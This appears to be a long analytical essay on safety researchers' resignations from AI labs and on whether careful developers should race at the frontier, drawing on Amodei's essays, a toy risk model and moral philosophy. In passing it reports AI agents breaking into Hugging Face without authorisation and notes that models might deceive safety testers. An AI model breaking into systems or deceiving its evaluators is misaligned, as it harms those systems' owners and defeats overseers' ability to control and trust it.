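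Zarkesh thinks distrust does practical harm by making it harder to slow down. His example is OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text. Labs guard these numbers because they reveal how quickly the models are improving. OpenAI published them with no assurance that anyone else would do the same, which Zarkesh calls "a true olive branch". According to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese news report on the letter, he was dismayed that Dario Amodei gave an important OpenAI safety disclosure a single sentence in an essay. He thinks it is hard to lead by example after alienating the people one hopes to influence, and he wants Amodei and Altman to spend more time talking.

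Zarkesh doesn't want Anthropic to close. He credits it with valuable alignment research, work on regulation, and sacrifices such as bringing in outside evaluators and delaying its next big pretraining run. But he says it has significantly accelerated the race. He blames its frontier models, the pressure it puts on OpenAI and Google, and Chinese companies' use of its models' outputs to train their own. He offers no measurements, so the claim rests on his judgement as someone who worked there.

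The letter doesn't on its own refute the case for careful developers, because an incentive to believe something doesn't make it false. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and distrusted its leaders from experience, and Saunders and Leike later gave the public reasons to distrust them too. Zarkesh told his former colleagues that he understood the history behind that distrust. OpenAI's conciliatory gesture may also serve OpenAI's interests, since, as he admits, a pacing system based on perplexity might favour it.

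People who resign can also fall into motivated reasoning, because they have given up a job, colleagues and perhaps a lot of money, and would find it painful to decide that they should have stayed. Zarkesh says that his reservations hardened during hundreds of conversations after he left. This may be because he was finally hearing the other side, or because he was now looking for reasons to support it.

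Still, the charge should worry a careful developer. If the leaders of three companies each believe their own company is the one the world can best trust with the lead, at least two of them are wrong, however sincere they are. Being wrong would feel much the same to them as being right. A company could partly protect itself against this mistake by writing down in advance what a rival would have to do to earn its trust. If nobody there can think of anything, the distrust probably no longer has much to do with how the rival behaves.

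### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* gives the standard account of the choice these people faced. When an organisation gets worse, its members or customers can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. The possibility of exit can make voice more effective, because managers listen more to people who might leave. But exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality, and would have complained most effectively, are often the first to leave.

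Hirschman noticed that leaving an organisation means something different when nobody can escape what it produces. Parents who move a child from a bad state school to a private one still live in a society that the bad school helps to shape. In the same way, a researcher who quits an AI company is still exposed to whatever it builds. In such cases, leaving makes most sense as a protest followed by a campaign from outside. Hirschman also saw that as an organisation gets worse, those who stay become more convinced that they must remain to prevent something worse still, which makes it harder for them to leave. He was thinking partly of American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Zarkesh describes a similar process in a whole company.

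Leaving makes a warning more believable. Sceptics often suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, but it is harder to suspect this of someone who has just given up his pay. paddo reports that Coxon left before any of his Anthropic shares had vested. Leaving can also free people to speak, which is why Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, quit Google in 2023. OpenAI's old exit terms show how much a company may want to keep people quiet even after they leave. But whether people need to leave in order to speak depends on the employer. Hubinger and Marks said alarming things in public and kept their jobs, and the 1,386 people who signed the July 2026 petition on pacing did so as employees.

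What a company loses when someone resigns depends on the job. If Coxon's replacement is just as skilled and less worried, Anthropic will train much the same model, perhaps slightly later. A less worried replacement for a safety researcher could do more harm, by running easier tests or giving way sooner in an argument about a release. Some people who leave are not replaced. According to The Obsolete Newsletter, OpenAI was disbanding the team of Miles Brundage, its senior adviser on readiness for AGI, when he resigned after more than six years. In such cases it is hard to know whether the leader's departure weakened the team or the leader left because the team was already too weak.

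Turner's case suggests that people who leave have often tried to change the company from inside first. He spent months at Google DeepMind trying to stop the military sales, and says that influential ethicists there and elsewhere chose to keep quiet. He probably wasn't giving up much influence when he left.

If worried people kept leaving, those who remained would probably be less worried. Marks's remark about senior staff suggests that this hasn't happened yet, at least at the companies he knows. But his remark is also a problem for the argument that worried people should stay, because very worried people already hold senior posts and the companies are still racing.

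### What followed Coxon's posts

Coxon's posts are the best test so far of what a resignation can achieve. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, that they reached "more than 100 million people overnight". X counts views rather than people, so the audience was probably smaller, though certainly huge. By 13 September the first post had 169 million views, while Leike's had drawn 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, got about one million in February 2026 when he resigned with the warning that "the world is in peril".

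Hubinger, Marks and Benton publicly agreed with Coxon almost immediately. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, said on 9 September that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September and told CNN the next day, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

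Coxon's posts influenced some of these events more clearly than others. Hubinger and Marks were answering him directly, so his posts clearly prompted what they said. The posts can't have produced Sanders's bill, because Lichtenberg describes Sanders as already working on it, but they gave him a much larger audience for it. It is harder to tell whether they prompted Amodei's essay. Four days is enough time to write an essay, but he might have been planning it for weeks, and his remark on CNN shows only that he was thinking about Coxon by then.

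Much else was happening around the time Coxon resigned. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had disclosed unauthorised break-ins by its own models about a week after OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August, and on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced its proof of a Millennium Prize problem. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, argued that the message was old and that people were at last scared enough to believe it. paddo gives more weight to the current employees who confirmed the story, since a company's own alignment lead rarely agrees with someone who is resigning.

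Coxon's posts also had some organised publicity. The Wall Street Journal ran an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, according to paddo, and several AI policy accounts shared the thread within a quarter of an hour. Torres (2026) wrote in *AI Safety, Explained* that the effort appeared coordinated. This may help explain why the posts spread so fast. It doesn't affect whether Coxon was right, and giving a newspaper a story early is ordinary practice.

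The most useful evidence is the comparison with Sharma, who was more senior than Coxon, had worked on safety at the same company, and gave a similar warning seven months earlier, but reached only a small fraction of Coxon's audience. Coxon wrote more bluntly and had better publicity, but the largest difference was probably the summer's incidents. A resignation seems to have the most effect when events have already made people ready to listen, so timing matters to anyone hoping to use one, though nobody can plan for an event like July's break-in.

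Attention also doesn't necessarily change what companies do. Nolan reported that OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, less than two weeks before Coxon quit. Amodei agreed with Coxon about the danger but ruled out a halt to training. By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed its next frontier pretraining run and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. These steps were much less than the temporary ban Coxon had suggested, but they were a real sacrifice for a company in a race, and his resignation may have helped colleagues who had wanted them all along.

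## The argument for careful developers staying at the frontier

Dario Amodei agreed with much of what Coxon said about the danger and still refused to halt Anthropic's training. He explained why in two essays, *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 and a sequel on 30 November, in which, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported, he also disclosed the training delay. The essays update an argument that Anthropic first set out in *Core views on AI safety* in March 2023. In its strongest form it runs like this:

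1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not this developer takes part.
2. How dangerous that AI is depends heavily on who builds it and how.
3. This developer is more careful than those that would take its place.
4. By working at the frontier, this developer lowers the total risk by more than it adds.

So the careful developer should build powerful AI and stay among the leaders.

As a hypothetical example, suppose three companies are equally likely to reach superintelligence first, and the risk of catastrophe depends only on which one does. The risk is 20% for two of them and 10% for the third, which is more careful. By taking part, the careful company lowers the overall risk from 20% to about 17%. But a third competitor may also make everyone hurry. If that raises each company's risk by a fifth, to 24% and 12%, the overall risk is back at 20%, so the careful company's participation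 has not reduced it.

Suppose the careful company's example persuades the other two to bring their risk down from 24% to 18%. The total falls to 16%. Making its own model perfectly safe would also lower the total only to 16%, because a rival still gets there first two times in three. This is why Amodei claims that Anthropic can lower the risk from everybody's models, not only that its own will be safe.

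### Can anyone change the odds?

In the November essay, Amodei recalls people talking about AI as if building it meant rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks this view is fundamentally wrong. Whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how well the developer tests them. The risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. Carefully built AI might also be one of the best defences against carelessly built AI. He concludes that the right choices can make the risks very small, though never zero.

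Amodei is surely right that the odds aren't fixed, but the claim that good choices can make them very small goes further. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this stronger claim more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz adds that Amodei has to take this position, because Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if competent operations and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

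Anthropic was less sure in 2023, when it described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing safety methods are largely good enough. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a great deal of focused work can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, safety is essentially unsolvable, "and so we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". Anthropic expected safety research to make the most difference in the intermediate scenario. In the pessimistic one, its job would be to collect evidence that safety methods don't work and raise the alarm. It said it should act as though it might be in the pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence that it was not.

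That evidence may be hard to get. Anthropic admitted that a pessimistic world might look just like an optimistic one until someone builds very powerful systems. A model that passes every test could be safe, or it could be good enough at deception to fool the testers. Anthropic's main hope for telling these cases apart was interpretability research, which it called "a big, risky bet". If that research fails, even a careful developer might learn which world it is in only after building a dangerous system.

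Amodei now writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This condition is real but weak, because it lets Anthropic continue until it is convinced that building AI safely is impossible, and people can stay unsure about that for a very long time. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence wouldn't meet the condition, since a company can lack a plan and still believe one is possible.

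### Research that needs the strongest models

In the oldest version of the argument, a place at the frontier could lower the total risk because safety research depends on it. In 2023, Anthropic expected the worst problems to appear only when AI was near human level, and it also had in mind safety methods that need large models. In one of them, Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. In another, debate, models argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. Researchers also need to know how safety methods hold up as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will probably require work on large models.

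The company said that renting access to someone else's model isn't enough, because researchers have to be able to look inside a model and retrain it. It also wanted an organisation that knew how to put new safety research into products quickly.

These are good reasons for having a strong model to work on, but much weaker reasons for releasing it or for having a better one than anybody else. Anthropic was able to study the first Claude in 2022 without releasing it. But each new model costs far more than the last, and a company that sells nothing will soon be unable to pay for one.

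Safety research can itself speed up the field. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. This makes the model better behaved and easier to sell. Anthropic acknowledged that people in AI safety often argue about whether the technique "really" was safety research, and replied that it was, because later safety methods were built on it. It was probably both safety research and product development, so it is hard to separate its safety benefit from how much it sped up the field.

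### The race to the top

Amodei calls Anthropic's influence on its rivals the "race to the top". He defines it as setting an example of responsible practice and relying on "market-like forces" to make competitors follow. He denies that it means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". A company can therefore pursue this strategy without building safe AI first, as long as it is successful enough for competitors to notice.

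His main example is hiring. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few candidates have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

This mechanism is plausible, because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of good researchers. But Amodei is describing his own company's influence, and readers can check his account by looking at what rivals adopted and when. Mowshowitz likes the practice but worries a little that candidates may praise X to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much X helps with recruiting.

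The mechanism should work best for practices that hurt a company less than losing a good researcher would, such as publishing test results or improving security. It should work much less well for slowing down, because if Anthropic delays a model by six months, a competitor that doesn't copy the delay can spend those months winning Anthropic's customers. Amodei accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and when it comes to speed, he asks for a law rather than relying on example alone.

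### Influence on law, and hiring

Governments listen to leading companies. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a mostly critical pseudonymous essay, grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. A developer that already follows a rule and still makes money can also show legislators that the rule won't ruin the industry.

Amodei made a similar case in October 2026, in an exchange with Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who scrutinises AI companies. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Amodei's reply. He said that Anthropic had played a key role in SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI, when supporting regulation was politically risky, and that it had argued for a stronger bill than the one that passed. In his November essay he outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators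 inside the companies. It would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control the pace of frontier development more generally.

The same influence can weaken the law. Calvin had criticised Anthropic for sharing with Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this better. In November he wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Dave Karpf, a media scholar who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, doubts that anyone should count on such good intentions. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the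 public.

Hiring also helps more directly, because people who want to shape the strongest models have to work where those models are built. Joe Carlsmith had led a research team at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that he would be helping to design Claude's character and the constitution that describes it. Only a company with a model like Claude could have offered him that job. But every such move takes someone away from the independent organisations that might check the companies' work. A reputation for safety also attracts people like Coxon, whose job was to make models more capable.

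### The cost of being ahead

Amodei acknowledges the main difficulty. The race to the top works better for the leading company, he writes, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has tried to manage this tension for six years and has made many mistakes, but that its record still validates the strategy. In a footnote he adds that a company that is behind can also pull its rivals upwards, but less powerfully.

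That footnote leaves room for a compromise in which a careful developer stays slightly behind the leader, giving up some influence to cause less acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks this makes racing for the lead a bad bargain. He thinks Anthropic's example encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards the "top", and that the top Anthropic has in mind is far from safe enough. Amodei had told Calvin that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" from the frontier, and that he had learned this repeatedly. Calvin also quoted Anthropic as saying "you can't do safety from second place", which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's footnote. Settling the matter would require comparing a leader's extra influence with the extra acceleration the leader causes, and both are hard to measure.

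The case for being in front has also grown since 2023. Anthropic worried then that excessive caution would leave the most safety-minded researchers with systems "far behind the frontier", which is a reason to stay close to it. The argument for leading is that a leader has more influence over its rivals, and *Core views* says little about rivals. The independent researcher Andy Matuschak complained in his notes on the document that it didn't explain why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. The race to the top is an answer to that objection. He also complained that the document ignored the enormous incentives to accelerate that Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would face. This second objection has become stronger as the company has grown, and Zarkesh would add altruistic incentives.

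### Why slow down now, and not in 2023?

In September, Amodei wrote that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because he didn't see what anybody would do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria".

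Two developments changed his mind. Since about the summer of 2026, AI has been helping to build its successors so effectively that progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. Hugging Face was then broken into, and he thinks every frontier company should treat the break-in as if it had happened to them. Models have also become "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thinks researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used that time for alignment.

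Amodei calls this pacing and distinguishes it from a halt. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The evaluators would have the same kind of access as employees, so that rivals wouldn't need to take each other's word. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's call for legislation in November partly answers this objection.

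Amodei still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first and partly because of the good AI could do. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In his view, delay would therefore also lead to deaths, and the benefits of a slower pace have to outweigh them.

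His view of 2023 is fairly convincing about laboratory work but less so about everything else people could have done with the time. Governments need years to write laws, train inspectors and negotiate agreements with one another, and they could have started before any model could hack a computer. Amodei himself lists time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down now.

His bacteria comparison is also hard to reconcile with *Core views*, in which Anthropic argued that safety research required building large models. If the models of 2023 could teach researchers so little about the most serious alignment risks, safety research on them can't have justified much acceleration at the time. A defender could answer that companies had to build the weaker models to get to the ones worth studying. But then most of the research benefit was still to come, while the field was already speeding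 up.

### If one of the premises is false

The four premises can fail separately, with different results.

If nobody else would build powerful AI, a careful developer that built it would be creating a danger that would not otherwise exist, and only AI's benefits could justify this. If others would build it but take five years longer, the developer's work would give the world five fewer years to prepare. Whether others would build it anyway, and how soon, is a large question. Amodei's hope that companies and governments can agree on a slower pace implies that the timing isn't fixed.

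A developer's care matters only if the danger of advanced AI depends on who builds it. If AI is safe no matter who builds it, a careful company does no harm but has no special reason to lead. If nobody can control it, only delay or a ban can help, and a respected company could do more damage than a reckless one by making the race look safer than it is.

If the developer were no more careful than its rivals, all three companies in the example would run a 24% risk, compared with 20% if it had stayed out. By joining, it would have made everyone hurry without any benefit to the world.

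The developer may also be right that it is more careful and that the others would go ahead without it, but still speed up the field by more than its example improves it. The company could easily miss this mistake because its beliefs about its own character are true. Its staff could still do useful work elsewhere by studying models that other companies release, running tests for governments, or campaigning for stricter laws. The company could also stay in business slightly behind the leaders.

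If the race to the top succeeds completely, rivals become as careful as the company they copied, and it no longer matters much which of them leads. A company that took the idea seriously would welcome that and stop trying so hard to stay in front.

### Every developer believes it is the careful one

OpenAI's founders didn't trust Google to lead, and Anthropic's founders didn't trust OpenAI. Nate Soares, who has long warned against building superintelligence, sees this as the usual excuse. Writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he says that leaders of AI companies regularly acknowledge a sizable chance that superintelligence would destroy humanity, but justify pursuing it by saying they can race more safely than their competitors. If people in their position tend to believe this whether or not it is true, their belief is very weak evidence for it.

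The best reply is that one company has to be the most careful, even if every company thinks it is the one. Outsiders can judge companies by what they have given up rather than by what they believe about themselves, since a careless company has little reason to turn down money. In his answer to Calvin, Amodei listed decisions that he said had cost Anthropic a great deal. They included its work on SB 53, very strict safeguards against biological weapons, a delay to a model called Mythos, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial, though he thinks other considerations forced several of the decisions.

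Calvin's own list supported the opposite conclusion. It included $500 billion in deals for computing power, massive spending to speed up AI research, and a new safety policy that dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop by itself. Amodei called the spending ordinary business and defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility. He also said some of Calvin's other examples were mistakes. Neither list settles the matter, but outsiders can check both, unlike the founders' sincerity.

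Even a good record would show only that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. It could be more careful than all of them and still not careful enough, which is roughly what Mowshowitz thinks. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) reproduces a statement that the centre and a group of prominent figures signed shortly before the company sold its shares. The signatories make a charge that could be true of even the most careful company in the industry: Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first".

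The comparison also depends on who would take the careful developer's place. Anthropic has argued, in remarks quoted by Lawfare, that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is", and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. But if Anthropic stopped, its customers, researchers and computing power wouldn't necessarily go to the least cautious company. Some would probably go to Google and some to OpenAI, and a few of the researchers might leave the field. Anthropic's extra care matters less if the companies likely to replace it are also fairly careful.

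Soares isn't sure whether it can be right to build such a dangerous technology on the grounds that you would do it more safely than someone else. He is confident that anyone who does so must also do everything they can to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary, and he doesn't think Anthropic has done that. He writes that Amodei changed the subject when Anderson Cooper asked him on television in September whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Eleven days after Soares published his criticism, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit that would bind Anthropic along with its competitors.

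## If someone else would build it anyway

Amodei's case for staying at the frontier depends on a forecast that somebody will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does. If the forecast is right, a careful company that stays out gives up its influence without stopping powerful AI from being built. Judging this argument requires knowing the company's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens if it takes part and what would happen if it didn't.

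"Someone else would build it anyway" can express three different claims. The easiest to defend is that somebody will build AGI sooner or later, because the rewards are enormous and many people are trying. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these projects can have had the money to train a frontier model, so the count mostly shows how hard a permanent worldwide ban would be. The claim also excuses very little by itself, just as the fact that everyone eventually dies doesn't excuse a poisoner.

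It is harder to show that somebody will build AGI just as soon. If a careful company stayed out, its rivals could hire some of its researchers and buy the chips it would have used, so the field would slow down less than you'd expect from the company's size. It would probably still slow down somewhat, because some of the company's investors wouldn't have backed a rival and because companies learn from one another. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first prominent model trained to reason at length before answering, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. DeepSeek may have been close already, or it may have learned from o1 where to spend its money, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

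People may also mean that whoever replaces the careful company will build AGI less safely. Whether that is true depends on who the replacement is, and it could be true even if the replacement took years longer to build it.

In his 2015 email to Elon Musk, Sam Altman gave his opinion on whether AI would arrive and who should build it. He didn't address whether a new laboratory would make it arrive sooner, the question critics now press hardest.

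### An invented example

Let R be the risk of catastrophe if the careful developer stays out. If it takes part, it finishes first with probability q, and its own model carries a lower risk, r. Its example makes its rivals more careful and cuts their risk by s. But its presence also makes everybody hurry, which adds a to the risk whoever wins. The total risk with the developer in the race is

q(r + a) + (1 − q)(R − s + a)

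This is lower than R only if

q(R − r) + (1 − q)s > a

The first term on the left is the extra safety of the developer's own model, weighted by the chance that it comes first. The second is the improvement in its rivals, weighted by the chance that one of them comes first. The sum must exceed a, the harm from acceleration.

Suppose R is 30%, r is 20%, q is one third and s is 2 percentage points. The left side comes to about 4.7 points, so the developer lowers the total risk as long as it adds less than that by speeding up the race. If it adds 2 points, the total falls from 30% to about 27.3%. These numbers are made up, but changing them one at a time shows which matter most.

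| Change to the starting numbers | Acceleration cost at which taking part stops helping |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7 points |
| The developer's own risk is 10% | 8.0 points |
| The developer's own risk is 30%, the same as its rivals' | 1.3 points |
| Its chance of finishing first is one in ten | 2.8 points |
| Its chance of finishing first is one in two | 6.0 points |
| Its example has no effect on rivals | 3.3 points |
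| Its example cuts rivals' risk by 6 points | 7.3 points |

The answer depends heavily on the gap in risk between the developer and its rivals, but not on the overall level of danger. If R were 90% and r were 80%, the answer would again be 4.7 points. An optimist and a pessimist about AI can therefore agree on whether a careful company should take part if they agree on how much its care would reduce the risk. In practice they usually disagree about that, because people who think nobody can control superintelligence also tend to think a careful company would fail almost as badly as a careless one.

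A company that races to raise its chance of finishing first from one third to one half can justify adding at most 1.3 percentage points to everyone's risk.

If losing a year of preparation adds 3 points to everyone's risk, the developer can bring AGI forward by up to 19 months before doing more harm than good. If a lost year adds 10 points, the limit is less than six months. So if Amodei is right that extra time was worth little in 2023 but is valuable now, that would excuse only the acceleration his company caused back then.

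The example also assumes that the rivals are certain to build AGI. Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance nobody builds it if the careful developer stays out, but that it is certain to be built if the developer enters. The room for acceleration shrinks from 4.7 points to 3.2, because staying out now has some chance of avoiding the danger entirely. If that chance is about 16%, there is no room left. So the argument may still work if the rivals would almost definitely build AGI, but not if they only probably would.

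No one can measure most of these quantities, so each company has to estimate its own. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an economic analysis of the race, describes "benevolent preemption", in which a developer believes its rivals are less safe and speeds up to protect the world from them. Suppose that three companies join the race one after another. Each believes that it has a one-in-three chance of winning, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if it wins and 30% if anyone else does, and that its joining adds 3 percentage points to the risk by speeding up the race. Even if it expects no influence on its rivals, each calculates that joining lowers the overall risk by a third of a point. If none of them is any safer than the others, together they have raised the risk by 9 points.

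### Glover's weapons scientist

Philosophers were arguing about this excuse long before AI companies used it. Jonathan Glover discussed it in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, later published in Polish (Glover, 2003). His example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover argues that if this excuse is valid, it is hard to think of a wicked act it wouldn't justify, because there will always be somebody willing to work even as a hired killer. But he also thinks that people who judge acts by their consequences, as he does, will find the excuse very hard to rebut.

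Glover thinks the obvious reply, "What if everyone did the same?", fails. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that the question has to include the fact that makes the scientist's case special, which is that someone equally qualified would otherwise take the job. If every qualified scientist took such a job whenever that was true, nothing much would change.

Glover's better reply is that the excuse covers only the most direct result of taking the job. A scientist who turns it down can look for more useful research, while a candidate who merely failed to get it probably wouldn't look as hard. The scientist's refusal may also make weapons work a little less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without seeming a hypocrite. If he takes the job intending to work slowly to hold the project back, he has to deceive people every day, and Glover doubts that he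 could keep the habit out of the rest of his life. Even so, an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospect of work might have good reason to accept.

Few AI researchers are in that position. An engineer who makes models more capable can usually find a well-paid job elsewhere, perhaps testing models, as Josh Engels now does at METR. The side effects are more mixed for an alignment researcher, whose most useful work may be inside the company.

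A company has much larger side effects than an employee. Glover emphasizes what he calls spirals, in which an act influences other people, whose acts influence still more. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls, so others sell too. A well-funded new AI company can start a similar spiral by convincing rivals and investors that AGI is close. Glover warns that it is often impossible to say where a spiral begins or how fast it will grow, which is one reason nobody has a good estimate of the harm from speeding up the race.

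An engineer might say instead that his own contribution is too small to matter. Glover answers with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village and each eat one villager's lunch. They later develop scruples, so on the next raid, when each of the hundred bowls holds a hundred beans, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are just as hungry as after the first raid.

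Glover concludes that when harm comes in degrees, each person who contributes is responsible for a fraction of it. He treats voting differently, because one extra vote for a candidate who is already winning changes nothing. Lost preparation time is more like the beans. If a thousand engineers together bring AGI a year closer, each has on average taken away about nine hours and done a thousandth of whatever harm the lost year does. An engineer still has the scientist's excuse if someone equally good would have taken his place, but he can't excuse himself by saying that nine hours is too little to matter.

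### Harm that several people cause together

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, begins by defending the counterfactual way of thinking, which judges an act by what would have happened without it. In his example, four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. Four people are ready to do it, and a fifth could either join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. The fifth person ought to save the ten, because the miners will live either way. Dividing the credit equally would wrongly favor joining the four, since each of the five would be credited with saving twenty lives. Likewise, a careful company can't justify itself by its share of a good outcome that others would have produced without it.

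Parfit then shows how judging one act at a time goes wrong. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither made any difference, given what the other did, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit therefore says that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The people responsible are the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

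Suppose two companies build the same uncontrollable system on the same day, and either system alone would have caused the catastrophe. Neither company's action made a difference by itself, but together they caused the catastrophe, and on Parfit's view both acted wrongly. Some philosophers go further and hold that contributing to a harm can be wrong even without such a joint effect.

Another of Parfit's cases gives more support to the careful developer. X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save somebody else's life, but only by doing something that also kills the poisoned man at once and without pain. Parfit thinks that Y should do it, and that X is the real murderer. A careful company may see itself as Y, rescuing what it can after reckless competitors have put the world in danger. But for the comparison to fit, the company must be building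 AGI only because the others are. If it would have built AGI even without them, it is more like one of the two gunmen.

Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Anthropic's view that it would be good "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". If every company is racing only because the others are, none of them can justify racing by pointing to a company that would build AGI anyway. Parfit calls situations like this co-ordination problems. Two people do best if both choose one option, second-best if both choose the other, and badly if they choose differently. If both choose the second-best option, each has done the best he could given what the other did, but they have missed a better outcome. Parfit says that anyone who could have persuaded the group to switch ought to have done so. A company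 that keeps racing because stopping alone would make things worse therefore has a duty to work for a joint stop, which is close to what Nate Soares asks of Anthropic.

Parfit also rejects the idea that very small chances don't count. It may be fine to ignore a one-in-a-million risk of killing one person, but an engineer designing a nuclear reactor should consider the same chance of killing a million. By that reasoning, an AI researcher with a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction is responsible for about 8,000 expected deaths. A safety researcher with the same chance of preventing extinction has an equally strong reason to stay.

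### The claim that China will build it

Governments make the same argument about countries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the usual assumptions behind the view that the United States should race. One is that advanced AI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. If it wouldn't, losing the race would be much less frightening. Another is that some other country, usually assumed to be China, is racing or soon will be. Otherwise, there is no urgent need to race.

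Max Tegmark thinks that racing helps make that last assumption true. In 2024 Amodei described an "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI by scaling it up quickly and restricting its adversaries' access to chips. Tegmark replied in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that if the West pursues this strategy, it "virtually guarantees that China will too", and that both sides will then cut corners on safety. He calls this a suicide race rather than an arms race that one side can win, because he expects people to build AGI before they know how to control it, so both sides lose as soon as either finishes. Katja Grace's *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) similarly argues that going fast is not clearly in a racer's own interest.

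Tegmark believes American AGI would be almost as dangerous as Chinese AGI, so the gap between R and r in the invented example is tiny. He also believes the acceleration cost is large, because it includes China's response.

There is some evidence that China isn't yet racing in this sense. Rendall and colleagues find that, at least in public, it doesn't obviously talk or act as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. The United States has also behaved inconsistently, allowing Nvidia to ship advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story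 becomes widely accepted.

The counter-reply is that American restraint wouldn't guarantee Chinese restraint. A secret programme would look much the same from outside as no programme. Even a government with no plan to build superintelligence could change its mind when it saw that it was within reach, and by then the United States might have given up its lead. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an October 2025 news report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

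This is a good reason to doubt that China would stay out forever, but much weaker evidence that it would build AGI just as soon. If Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, as Shaya Zarkesh says they do with Anthropic's, slower American progress would probably slow them down too.

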